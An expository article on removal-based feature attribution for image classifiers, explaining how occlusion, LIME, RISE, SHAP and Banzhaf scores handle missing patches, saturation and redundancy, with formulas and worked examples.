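# Feature removal and missingness in attribution methods

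## Explaining a prediction by removing parts of the input

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in a forum post or an entry in a patient's record, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. This score is called the part's attribution. People use attributions mostly to check whether a model is right for a good reason. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The scores showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

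Many attribution methods remove parts of the input, run the model again, and measure how much the output changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 such methods and traced their reasoning to Mill's method of difference, a nineteenth-century rule for finding a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one circumstance. Gradient methods instead measure how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in each part of the input.

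### A dog that fills the photograph

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" with probability 0.98, and the dog takes up most of the frame. Suppose also that we divide the photograph into a grid of 196 squares and cover each square in turn, leaving the others visible, and the probability stays at 0.98 every time. If a square's score is the change in probability caused by covering it, then every square scores zero, whether it shows the dog or the carpet. But the dog's squares can't all be irrelevant, because covering all of them would leave only the carpet visible.

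A *feature* is any part of the input that gets a score of its own. Here the features are the squares, or *patches*. A *coalition*, written S, is the set of patches left visible to the model, and everything outside S is removed. The *value function* v(S) is the model's output for the explained class, in this case the probability of "dog", when only the patches in S are visible. With D for the full set of 196 patches, v(D) = 0.98. The *marginal contribution* of patch i to a coalition S that lacks it is the change in output when i joins:

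$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

These terms come from cooperative game theory, where players form coalitions and v(S) is the profit that coalition S earns. Covering only the ear measures just one of the ear's marginal contributions, the one where S contains the other 195 patches.

The ear also has a marginal contribution to every other coalition that lacks it, and these contributions can vary widely. Suppose, as a simplification, that the dog covers 120 patches and the classifier outputs 1 if at least ten of them are visible and 0 otherwise. Adding the ear to a coalition with three other dog patches changes nothing, because four are too few. Adding it to a coalition with exactly nine raises the output from 0 to 1. Adding it to a coalition with all 119 others changes nothing, because the output is already 1. Whether the ear matters therefore depends on which other patches are visible.

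The ear is dispensable in the full photograph because of *redundancy*, meaning that several features carry the same evidence, so the model can lose any one of them and keep its prediction. *Saturation* is a condition of the output in which it stays nearly constant when someone removes or changes a feature that carries evidence. Covering a square of carpet also leaves the output flat, but the carpet carries no evidence of a dog, so its score of zero is correct. The ear's score of zero is an artefact of saturation, and nothing in the two measurements distinguishes it from the carpet's.

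Occlusion, which means covering parts of an image to see how a prediction changes, began with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). Zeiler and Fergus asked whether a network locates the object in a picture or merely uses the surrounding scene. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square hid the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". One cover was enough here, presumably because it hid the whole face and the rest of the dog was weak evidence for the breed. Zeiler and Fergus displayed three such images, which show that occlusion can find the evidence behind a prediction but are too few to tell how often it does.

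*Missingness* is the absence of a feature from the input. Covering a patch with a grey square, which has stood in for removal so far, does not achieve this, because the model still receives grey pixels. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a dog in its owner's arms. Suppose we want to know what the model would predict without the owner. A person can ignore that part of the picture, but most image models can't, so whoever runs the experiment has to imitate ignoring it.

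### Patches, tokens and holes

How well missing input can be imitated depends on the architecture. A convolutional network, the type that Zeiler and Fergus studied, slides small filters across a grid of pixels (7 by 7 pixels each in the first layer of their model). At every position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by learned weights and adds up the products. Every pixel needs a value for this calculation, so a removed region must still be filled with some colour. Even a zero represents a colour in their model, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted each pixel's average over the training set before feeding an image to the network. A zero in the input therefore stands for the average colour at that position.

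A vision transformer handles the picture differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, an architecture from language processing that operates on a sequence of word-like units called tokens, and fed it pieces of an image in place of words. An image of H by W pixels, cut into squares of P by P, gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels with 16 by 16 patches, that is 14 rows of 14, or 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, one per pixel and colour channel. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector, and the model adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks where in the image the patch came from. At the start of training these position vectors contain no information about which patches are neighbours; the model has to learn that from data. One extra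 token, which belongs to no patch, goes at the front of the sequence. The 197 tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, where the new vector for each token is a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, and a final classification layer uses only the extra token to produce the class probabilities.

Self-attention works on sequences of any length, up to the limits of memory, so a transformer can run on an image with patches missing, which a convolutional network can't do. To remove the dog's ear, one can delete its token and run the model on the rest. The remaining patches keep their position embeddings, so the nose is still marked as being where it was. Jain and colleagues proposed this as a more natural form of missingness. It avoids having to cover the ear with a grey square, but experiments are needed to test whether a model that always received 196 patches in training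 produces sensible output from 60 of them.

### Three choices behind every removal-based score

Specifying a removal-based explanation means choosing how to remove features, which output to observe, and how to summarise the observations as scores. Covert and colleagues showed that these three choices are independent, so any option for one can go with any option for the others, and they built more than 60 new methods by combining options in new ways.

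The removal rule has to turn a model that takes every feature as input into a function of the visible ones. Covert and colleagues require this function to return the same output for any two images that agree on the patches in S, whatever the hidden patches contain. Filling the hidden patches with a fixed baseline value such as grey meets this requirement, and so does averaging the output over many fillings drawn from other data. Blurring does not, because a blurred patch still depends on its original content. For example, a large, smooth object such as a mountain looks almost the same after blurring.

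The output is usually the probability of the class being explained, but a method can also measure the model's error against the true label, for one image or over a whole dataset. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) count only two main choices and leave the choice of output to a footnote, since they deal only with individual predictions. It deserves a little more attention when the prediction is saturated. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 is hardly visible on a plot that runs from 0 to 1, but the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), fall from 6.9 to 4.6. Some of the flatness in the dog photograph could therefore come from the scale of measurement. If the log-odds are flat too, the flatness has another source, probably redundant patches.

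A summary is necessary because nobody can look at all the coalitions. With 196 patches there are 2^196 of them, about 10^59. Removing each patch once takes only 196 runs of the model plus one on the full image, which explains much of the appeal of doing it that way. The other summaries combine outputs from many coalitions, in practice from a sample. Four well-known methods fit into the scheme as follows:

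- Occlusion, from Zeiler and Fergus, covers one region at a time with grey, observes the class probability, and scores the region by the drop.
- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out random sets of superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels), observes the class probability, and scores each superpixel by its weight in a sparse linear model fitted to the results.
- RISE, the subject of *RISE* (2018) by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, dims random parts of the image down to zero, observes the class probability, and scores each pixel by the mean output over the masks that leave it visible.
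- SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) by Lundberg and Lee, averages the model's output over likely values of the hidden features and scores each feature by its Shapley value, an average of marginal contributions in which every coalition size has equal total weight.

A method's name does not always determine all three choices. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the hidden superpixels in LIME as greyed out. Lundberg and Lee, describing the same method a year later, say each hidden superpixel takes the average of its neighbours. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to scanned pages, uses a reference colour fixed in advance. On a white page of text, a grey block is a very different input from a white one, so the resulting scores could differ even if the sampling and the linear model stay the same.

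Something similar holds for SHAP, whose reputation rests partly on a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods whose scores add up to approximate the model's output, only Shapley values have three properties. The scores must sum to the difference between the prediction and a base value. A feature that is absent from the original input must score zero, a property they call "missingness", using the word more narrowly than this section does. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before to every coalition, its score must not fall. But the theorem does not determine which value function v to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, points out that this choice remains open and has its own consequences. Two people can both compute the unique Shapley values for the dog photograph, one with grey fillings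 and one with deleted tokens, and get different answers.

### A still output and a misleading one

All of these scores depend on v(S) changing when the evidence changes, and redundancy can prevent that. Lin and colleagues write several summaries as weighted sums of the outputs on partial inputs, including leave-one-out (removing each feature alone from the full input), the Shapley value, RISE, and the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's marginal contributions equally over all coalitions. If the output is the same number c for every coalition that a summary gives any real weight, the positive and negative terms cancel for leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf, and every patch scores zero. For RISE, every patch scores c. Either way, the map doesn't distinguish between patches. Applying a better formula to the same outputs won't change that, but using different coalitions might.

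Petsiuk and colleagues found a related effect while designing a test that deletes the most important pixels step by step. Blurring small regions worked poorly because a good classifier can usually infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse information left in the blur. They set the regions to a constant colour instead.

Filling removed regions with a constant colour can change the output for reasons other than lost evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of revealing pixels on a plain canvas, where a classifier may label the picture a balloon if the visible region happens to be oval. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, predicted "crossword puzzle", a plausible label for a grid of black squares. An attribution method would count the fall in the probability of "flatworm"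 as evidence lost with the hidden patches, although the squares themselves caused much of it. Jain and colleagues call the systematic form of this error missingness bias.

Avoiding one of these problems tends to make the other worse. Removing many patches together gets past redundancy, but the more patches are removed, the less the input resembles the training data. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, observed both effects when they deleted random patches using several techniques. With under a quarter of the patches missing, most techniques left the predictions close to those for the full image, especially on a dataset where the objects are large. Beyond that, the techniques that used the original model without further training did worse as more patches were removed. If the probability of "dog" falls after 150 of the 196 patches are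 removed, the cause could be that too little of the dog remains, or that the model has never processed an image with so many patches missing.

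## How a classifier's output falls as image patches are removed

Take the photograph of the dog again, remove its patches one at a time in random order, and run the classifier after each removal until nothing is left. Averaging the outputs over many random orders gives a curve. If the image has n patches and c of them are visible, the height of the curve is the mean output over all coalitions of that size:

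$$\bar v(c) = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{c}} \sum_{|S| = c} v(S)$$

When the object is large, the curve tends to stay flat for a long time and then fall steeply. The simplified classifier from earlier, which outputs 1 if at least ten of the dog's 120 patches are visible, shows why. A random coalition of c patches contains about 120c/196 dog patches, so it reaches ten when c is about 16. With 25 patches visible, the output is still 1 for about 99% of coalitions. With 16 visible, it is 1 for a little over half of them, and with ten visible, for fewer than 1%, because all ten would have to show the dog. The curve is therefore still flat when three quarters of the image has been removed. It falls much sooner if the dog is smaller. If the dog covers only 20 patches and the classifier still needs ten, the curve passes one half when about half of the image is gone.

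### Accuracy with most of the image missing

Real classifiers have no such sharp threshold, but some behave similarly. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested models on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. They set randomly chosen patches to zero and measured how often the model's top class was correct, averaging over five runs. With half of the patches removed, a small vision transformer called DeiT-S was right on 70% of the images. With 80% removed, DeiT models were up to about 60% accurate. The larger DeiT-B was right on 37% of the images with 90% removed, which leaves only about 20 patches.

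ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about as many parameters as DeiT-S, scored 0.1% with half of the patches removed, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Lost evidence can't explain this score, since DeiT-S recognised most images after the same kind of removal. Naseer and colleagues also shrank whole images to 128 by 128 pixels and placed them in a corner of a black 224 by 224 frame. These images keep every part of the object but lose some detail. DeiT-S averaged 62.9% on them and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. The black area itself probably causes most of ResNet-50's errors, so the network's early drop in accuracy is weak evidence about how much of an object a classifier needs.

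The curve also depends on the size of the removed pieces, so a claim that a model tolerates losing half the image is incomplete without that size. When Naseer and colleagues removed squares from a coarse 4 by 4 grid, the transformers lost much of their advantage over the convolutional network. They suggest that such large blocks tend to hide every cue to the object at once. With 50% of the image gone, the models generally did worse when the loss was scattered over single pixels than when whole patches were missing, possibly because scattered loss damages every patch, while patch removal leaves the remaining patches intact. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) gives separate results for squares of 28, 16 and 8 pixels.

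Training also affects how accurate a model is when patches are missing. *DropKey* (2022) tested a transformer called T2T-24 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With 30% of the patches removed, the model reached 75.7% accuracy when trained with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. It reached 78.0% when trained with DropKey, a variant that drops parts of the attention calculation. With 90% removed, the DropKey version reached 29.7%.

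### Three datasets and seven ways to remove a patch

Accuracy only registers a change when another class overtakes the correct one. Covert and colleagues, in their work on vision transformers, used a finer measure that compares all the class probabilities before and after removal. They ran the experiment on three datasets:

- ImageNette, which contains photographs from ten ImageNet classes;
- MURA, which contains X-rays of bones and joints that the model has to classify as normal or abnormal;
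- Oxford-IIIT Pets, which contains photographs of cats and dogs of 37 breeds.

For each dataset they trained a ViT-Base classifier, a medium-sized vision transformer with the usual 196 patches. They then removed random sets of patches in seven ways. Five used the classifier unchanged. Attention masking sets the attention scores of the removed patches to a very large negative number before the softmax, the step that turns scores into weights. The removed patches then get a weight of zero, as if their tokens had been deleted. A variant applies the mask after the softmax, which leaves the remaining weights adding up to less than one. The other three set the patch's pixels to zero, set its token vector to zero, or replaced the patch with a random one from the dataset. The last two methods used a surrogate, a copy of the classifier fine-tuned on images with missing patches to reproduce the original's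 full-image predictions. One surrogate used attention masking and the other used zeroed pixels.

The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If f is the original prediction for the full image and g the prediction from the visible patches, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, g) = \sum_y f_y \ln \frac{f_y}{g_y}$$

where y runs over the classes. It is zero when the two predictions agree. For a two-class model that gives "dog" 0.98 on the full image, a drop to 0.95 produces a divergence of about 0.01, and a drop to 0.5 produces about 0.60.

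Some divergence is unavoidable. Many different images could share the same visible patches, some with a dog behind the hidden ones and some with a cat. The best possible output is the average of the full-image predictions over all those images. Write this average as f̄(S). A derivation by Covert and colleagues splits the expected divergence into a part that doesn't depend on g and a part that does:

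$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, g)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f \,\|\, \bar f(S))\big]}_{\text{information lost}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar f(S) \,\|\, g)}_{\text{handling error}}$$

Handling error is how far the model's output lies from the best guess that the visible patches allow. The information lost depends only on which patches are hidden, so it is the same for all seven techniques, and any gap between two techniques' curves comes entirely from handling error.

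The divergence stayed small for most techniques with under 25% of the patches missing, especially on ImageNette, and then grew for the five techniques without fine-tuning. The two surrogates performed about equally well, and better than all the others at every number of patches. Results were similar for top-1 accuracy, the measure that Naseer and colleagues used. A surrogate that receives the same patches stays closer to the original prediction, so much of the fall in an ordinary classifier's output when many patches are missing is due to errors in how it handles missing patches.

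Covert and colleagues also tracked the probability of the true class as they removed patches in random order, using the surrogate with attention masking. Averaged over the whole range from the full image to an empty one, this probability was 0.951 on ImageNette, 0.847 on MURA and 0.845 on Pets. The ImageNette average implies a very long plateau, because a probability can't exceed 1 and the curve can therefore lie below one half over at most a tenth of its range. The average probability of the true class stays above one half until about 19 of the 196 patches are left, and perhaps for longer. For MURA and Pets, the same calculation shows only that it stays above one half until about 60 patches are left.

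Covert and colleagues suggest that ImageNette tolerates so much removal because its large objects make the model more robust. They did not measure the objects, so the link between object size and the number of patches needed is inferred from differences between datasets, which also differ in other ways. With every patch hidden, a good surrogate outputs roughly the average prediction for the dataset, which is about 0.1 for ten equally common classes and much higher for two, as in MURA. MURA's curve therefore has less far to fall, but its mean is still lower than ImageNette's, possibly because the signs of an abnormality are small or because the classifier is less certain to begin with.

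The Pets results suggest that object size is only part of the explanation. Telling a boxer from another dog takes more specific evidence than telling a dog from a parachute, however much of the frame the boxer fills. Covert and colleagues found that the patches their attributions marked as important in Pets often showed distinctive details, such as a boxer's mouth or the fur pattern of an Egyptian Mau. A more direct test would sort the images within one dataset by how much of the frame the object covers and record how many patches the model needs for each.

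### Probabilities flatten near 1

A plateau in the probability can also arise without any overlap in the evidence. The last layer of a classifier produces a *logit* for each class, an unbounded score z, and the softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the logits for "dog", "cat" and "fox" are 12, 4 and 3, and that removing some patches lowers them to 8, 2 and 1. The dog's logit falls by 4, but its probability falls only from 0.9995 to 0.9966. The log-odds, which compare the dog with all the other classes together, fall from 7.7 to 5.7.

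Two invented classifiers show how this flattening differs from redundancy. Both classify the photograph whose dog covers 120 patches, and both have log-odds of −2 with no patches visible and 10 with all of them visible. The *adding* classifier's log-odds rise by 0.1 for each visible dog patch. The *capped* classifier's log-odds rise by 1.2 for each of the first ten visible dog patches and then stay constant. The table assumes that random removal leaves the dog's share of the visible patches unchanged.

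| Patches removed | Dog patches left | Adding: log-odds | Adding: probability | Capped: log-odds | Capped: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120 | 10 | over 0.999 | 10 | over 0.999 |
| 50% | 60 | 4 | 0.982 | 10 | over 0.999 |
| 75% | 30 | 1 | 0.731 | 10 | over 0.999 |
| 90% | 12 | −0.8 | 0.310 | 10 | over 0.999 |
| 95% | 6 | −1.4 | 0.198 | 5.2 | 0.994 |
| 100% | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | −2 | 0.119 |

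Both classifiers' probabilities barely change as the first half of the image is removed, but the adding classifier's log-odds fall by six units. Each of its dog patches contributes separately, and its probability stays flat only because the total is far more than a probability near 1 requires. In the capped classifier, the patches are interchangeable, and the log-odds are as flat as the probability.

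Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities corrects the ear's score for the adding classifier but not for the capped one. Removing only the ear from the full photograph lowers the adding classifier's probability by about five millionths, which is easy to mistake for zero, but it lowers the log-odds by 0.1, the ear's correct share. For the capped classifier, the ear's score is zero on either scale, because 119 dog patches remain and ten are enough to produce the maximum output.

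Explaining logits or log-odds instead of probabilities has drawbacks. A raw logit has no fixed zero point. If every logit falls by four units, all the probabilities stay the same, but an explanation of the dog's logit alone would show a large loss. Log-odds avoid this problem but magnify changes among tiny probabilities. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 0.5 to 0.99, although neither tiny probability would affect anyone's decision. Covert and colleagues explain probabilities, so their long plateau on ImageNette could come from flattening, redundancy or both.

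The model's internal representation may keep changing along the plateau. Naseer and colleagues compared the final class token, the vector from which the model computes its logits, for full and occluded images. In DeiT-B, the correlation between the two was 0.90 with 25% of the patches dropped, 0.77 with 50% and 0.56 with 75%. Naseer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness, and the correlations are much higher than ResNet-50's, which were 0.32, 0.13 and 0.07. But DeiT-B's correlations also decline steadily over a range where accuracy holds up fairly well. Some of the flatness may therefore come from the output scale, though a vector can also change in directions that don't affect the logit in question.

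### How much of an image is enough

The accuracy figures show that surplus evidence is common. DeiT-S is right on 70% of images when it loses a random half of the patches. The hidden half is also random, so the model should be right on 70% of images if it sees only that half. Each half then fails in 30% of cases, so either half is enough for the correct label in at least 40% of cases, even if the two never fail together. No single patch can be indispensable in those cases, because the two halves share no patches. The adding classifier would also produce this result, so it is evidence of surplus but not of interchangeable patches.

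Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that preserve a prediction. They studied three types of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes. Their procedure repeatedly masks the pixel whose removal lowers the model's confidence least, replacing it with the average value over all images. It then searches the pixels masked last for a minimal set that still gives the predicted class a probability of at least 99%. These sets contained on average less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels, and people could not recognise anything in them.

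The networks were also as accurate on images reduced to 5% of their pixels as on full images, and their mean confidence rose by 0.012 to 0.035, depending on the network. An additive classifier whose pixels all count in favour of the predicted class couldn't do this, because removing any pixel would lower its log-odds. Given the pixels that remained, at least some of the removed ones must have been useless or harmful to the prediction.

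These results seem at odds with ResNet-50's collapse at 50% removal, since both concern convolutional networks. The main difference is how the surviving pixels were chosen. A search needs to find only one favourable set among very many, while random removal tests typical sets, and Carter and colleagues found that random sets of 5% were far less predictive than the selected ones. The favourable sets were also specific to one model. A ResNet-18 classified images reduced to its own selected 5% of pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet-18 with different random starting weights reached only 25.8% on the same images. If the pixels had contained ordinary evidence of a dog or a truck, the second network should have classified more of the images correctly.

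Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels nevertheless carry real statistical signals, because new classifiers trained only on such reduced images, with 5% of the pixels kept for CIFAR-10 and 10% for ImageNet, lost little test accuracy. But they used the original model to select the pixels, so the pixels' positions could reveal its prediction to the new classifier. Covert and colleagues raise a similar concern about retraining on images with important patches removed, because the new model can use the gap's shape and position. The safest conclusion about the original classifier is that a small fraction of the pixels can be enough for its prediction. Searching for a single smallest set does not show whether other pixels in the image could substitute for those in the set.

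### Locating the fall

Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe a quantity that shows where along the curve the output changes. Their cardinality-based Shapley value assigns a score to each coalition size c, from 1 to n, and none to individual features. The score is the average change in output from coalitions of size c − 1 to coalitions of size c:

$$\phi^{C}_c = \bar v(c) - \bar v(c-1)$$

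The score for size c is the slope of the random-removal curve at that size, read from the empty image towards the full one. It measures how much the output changes when patches are revealed in random order and the c-th one appears, whichever patch that is. Naudot and colleagues note that this score coincides with the Υ-value, which Torra defined in 2024 using such sequences. The scores for all sizes add up to the difference between the output for the full image and the output with nothing visible.

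For the simplified classifier with the threshold of ten dog patches, the scores are zero below c = 10. The tenth dog patch appears on average at about the sixteenth reveal, and there is almost no further gain after the twenty-fifth. High scores at small sizes indicate that a few patches are enough, wherever they lie, while high scores near c = n indicate that the model needs nearly all its features together. Naudot and colleagues computed the scores for a fraud classifier on synthetic data and found that its strongest evidence appeared only when enough of the relevant signals were present.

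The accuracies that Naseer and colleagues measured can be read in roughly the same way. As the number of visible patches drops from 98 to 39, accuracy falls by about 0.2 percentage points per patch removed. From 39 to 20 it falls by more than one point per patch, and over the last 20 by nearly two. These figures combine DeiT models of different sizes, so the exact rates mean little, but accuracy clearly falls faster when few patches remain.

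Estimating the scores for one image takes little compute. A single random order takes 197 runs of the model, from no patches to all 196, and gives one sample for every coalition size. But averaging discards information. A mean output of 0.5 at some size could mean that every coalition gives 0.5, or that half give 1 and half give 0. Opposite effects can also cancel. In an example from Naudot and colleagues, the output is 1 with only the first of two features, −1 with only the second, and 0 with both or neither. Every score is zero, although each feature changes the output.

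The scores also can't distinguish the dog's ear from the carpet, because each one averages the jumps in output at a given number of visible patches, regardless of which patch is added next. Ordinary Shapley values use the same jumps from the same random orders, but average them separately for each patch, over all the positions at which it can be added. The two sets of scores therefore have the same total.

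## Removing one patch, half the patches, or every number of patches

To score the dog's ear separately from the carpet, a method has to add or remove the ear patch, and its designer has to choose how many other patches are visible when it does. For a saturated prediction, this choice largely determines the score. The simplified classifier needs ten dog patches, so a method that never tests the ear with exactly nine other dog patches visible gives it a score of zero.

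### Three averages of the same differences

Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, sort a feature's marginal contributions by the number of features already visible. With n patches in the full set D, the average contribution of patch i when it becomes the j-th visible patch is

$$\Delta_j(i) = \binom{n-1}{j-1}^{-1} \sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\} \\ |S| = j-1}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

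Leave-one-out, the Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are all weighted averages of these n numbers. Leave-one-out uses only the contribution at j = n, where every other patch is already visible:

$$\gamma_i = v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

Naudot and colleagues call this the counterfactual value, since it compares the actual input with one in which only patch i is absent. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition that lacks patch i:

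$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The Shapley value gives equal weight to every coalition size:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The Shapley value of patch i is also the average change in output when patch i appears, if all the patches are revealed in random order. Patch i is equally likely to take any position in that order, so every number of patches revealed before it gets the same weight.

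The Banzhaf and Shapley formulas differ only in how they weight coalitions, but with 196 patches that difference has a large effect. Only 195 coalitions contain exactly one patch other than the ear, while about 3 × 10^57 contain 97. Banzhaf weights every coalition equally, so small coalitions together get almost no weight.

| Score | Weight on Δ_j | Total weight on coalitions with fewer than 50 patches |
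|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 for j = n, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | C(n−1, j−1) / 2^(n−1) | about one in a trillion |
| Shapley | 1/n | about a quarter |

Small coalitions matter because a saturated classifier's output tends to fall when few patches remain, as it did on ImageNette, but the Banzhaf value gives these coalitions practically no weight.

### Random masks hide about half the image

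Drawing a coalition uniformly at random is the same as tossing a fair coin for each patch. With n patches, the number left visible has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. For 196 patches, the mean is 98 and the standard deviation is 7, and about 96% of draws leave between 84 and 112 patches visible.

LIME works this way in practice. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) draws LIME's coalitions uniformly because the official LIME code does so. LIME also weights the sampled coalitions by their similarity to the full image, but the paper notes that the default weighting for images has much the same effect as uniform sampling. This makes sense because a weight that depends on size has little effect when nearly all the samples are about the same size. LIME usually works with superpixels. With 50 of them, the spread is somewhat wider as a share of the total, at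 25 visible superpixels give or take 3.5.

LIME is also exactly linked to the Banzhaf value. Suppose we draw coalitions uniformly and fit a linear model to the outputs, with an intercept but without LIME's weights or complexity penalty. With enough samples, the coefficient of patch i approaches the mean output when i is visible minus the mean output when it is hidden, which is the Banzhaf value. Covert and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a method that scores training examples, and they cite earlier work in which LIME and Banzhaf attributions were similar.

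RISE depends on a setting, the probability p that a part of the image stays visible. If its masks hid each patch independently, the score of patch i would be

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid i \text{ visible}] = \mathbb{E}[v] + (1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[v \mid i \text{ visible}] - \mathbb{E}[v \mid i \text{ hidden}]\big)$$

At p = 1/2, the bracket on the right is the Banzhaf value, so RISE ranks the patches in the same order as the Banzhaf value does. The match is approximate in practice because RISE's real masks are smooth and coarser than the patch grid. At p = 0.1, only about a tenth of the image would be visible, and RISE would measure something quite different.

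### A worked example

Suppose an object covers m of the 196 patches, and the output is 1 if at least t of them are visible and 0 otherwise. The object's patches all play the same role, so each method gives them the same score, and it gives background patches zero.

- *Leave-one-out.* Removing one object patch leaves m − 1. The output changes only if that is fewer than t, so the score is 1 if t = m and 0 otherwise.
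- *Banzhaf.* An object patch changes the output only when exactly t − 1 of the other m − 1 object patches are visible. With a fair coin for each patch, the probability of this is C(m−1, t−1) / 2^(m−1), and the background patches have no influence on it.
- *Shapley.* In a random order, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the t-th object patch appears. Each of the m object patches is equally likely to be the t-th, so the score is 1/m, whatever t is.

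A similar argument gives the average number of random removals needed to change the output. The output changes when the (m − t + 1)-th object patch is removed. In a random order, the k-th of m object patches comes at position k(n+1)/(m+1) on average. For n = 196, m = 60 and t = 6, k is 55, which gives 55 × 197 / 61, or about 178 removals.

| Object patches m | Needed t | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley | Random removals until the output flips |
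|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0 | C(59,5)/2^59 ≈ 9 × 10^−12 | 1/60 | 178 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 49 |
| 60 | 30 | 0 | C(59,29)/2^59 ≈ 0.10 | 1/60 | 100 |

For the large, redundant object in the top row, the Banzhaf value is correct in principle, because it scores the object slightly higher than the background. But the difference is too small to measure by sampling, since a uniformly drawn coalition contains fewer than six object patches only about once in 190 billion draws. If we run LIME with a million samples, the output will almost certainly be 1 every time, so the best linear fit will have a coefficient of zero for every patch.

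All the methods handle the small object in the middle row well, because each of its three patches is indispensable. In the bottom row, the output changes when about half of the object is visible. Most of the Banzhaf value's weight is also there, and each object patch's Banzhaf value is about six times its Shapley value. Half-size coalitions are therefore a good choice for some images, but it is hard to know which ones.

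A natural remedy for LIME or RISE is to hide more of the image. If each patch stays visible with probability p, the Banzhaf formula for an object patch becomes

$$\beta_i(p) = \binom{m-1}{t-1} p^{\,t-1} (1-p)^{m-t}$$

For m = 60 and t = 6, lowering p from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score from 9 × 10^−12 to 0.17. With t = 30, the same change lowers it from 0.10 to about 2.5 × 10^−14. No single masking rate suits both classifiers. The Shapley value avoids having to choose one, because it is the average of this score over all masking rates:

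$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \beta_i(p)\, dp$$

We can see why by giving each patch an arrival time drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Each patch has arrived by time p with probability p, and the arrival times put the patches in a random order.

Real outputs change more gradually than the step function, so the differences between methods are far less extreme. In the adding classifier from earlier, each of 120 dog patches raises the log-odds by 0.1. On the probability scale, each dog patch has a leave-one-out score of about 0.000005, a Banzhaf value of about 0.002 and a Shapley value of about 0.007. The Banzhaf value is still too small, but by a factor of about four instead of a billion as with the step function. On the log-odds scale, all three are exactly 0.1.

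The step function also ignores differences between real patches. A dog's face probably carries more evidence than a stretch of its back, and some patches count against the predicted class. The step function also assumes that the classifier is as reliable on an image with six visible patches as on a full one. That is a poor assumption without fine-tuning, and the resulting errors tend to affect the Shapley value more than the Banzhaf value because the Shapley value gives more weight to nearly empty images.

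### Small scores with a long tail

*Stochastic Amortization* contains some evidence that real Banzhaf and LIME scores are often small. Covert and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of sampling coalitions separately for every image. They trained a network, called an explainer, to predict all 196 scores directly from the image. The training targets were cheap, noisy estimates of the scores, and the training minimised the squared error. If a(x) is the vector of exact scores for image x, ã(x) a noisy estimate that is right on average, and a_θ(x) the explainer's prediction, then

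$$\mathbb{E}\,\|a_\theta(x) - \tilde a(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|a_\theta(x) - a(x)\|^2 + \text{noise variance}$$

The noise variance doesn't depend on the explainer, so training on noisy targets leads towards the same solution as training on exact ones. For Shapley values on ImageNette, the explainer's predictions were much more accurate than the noisy estimates used to train it.

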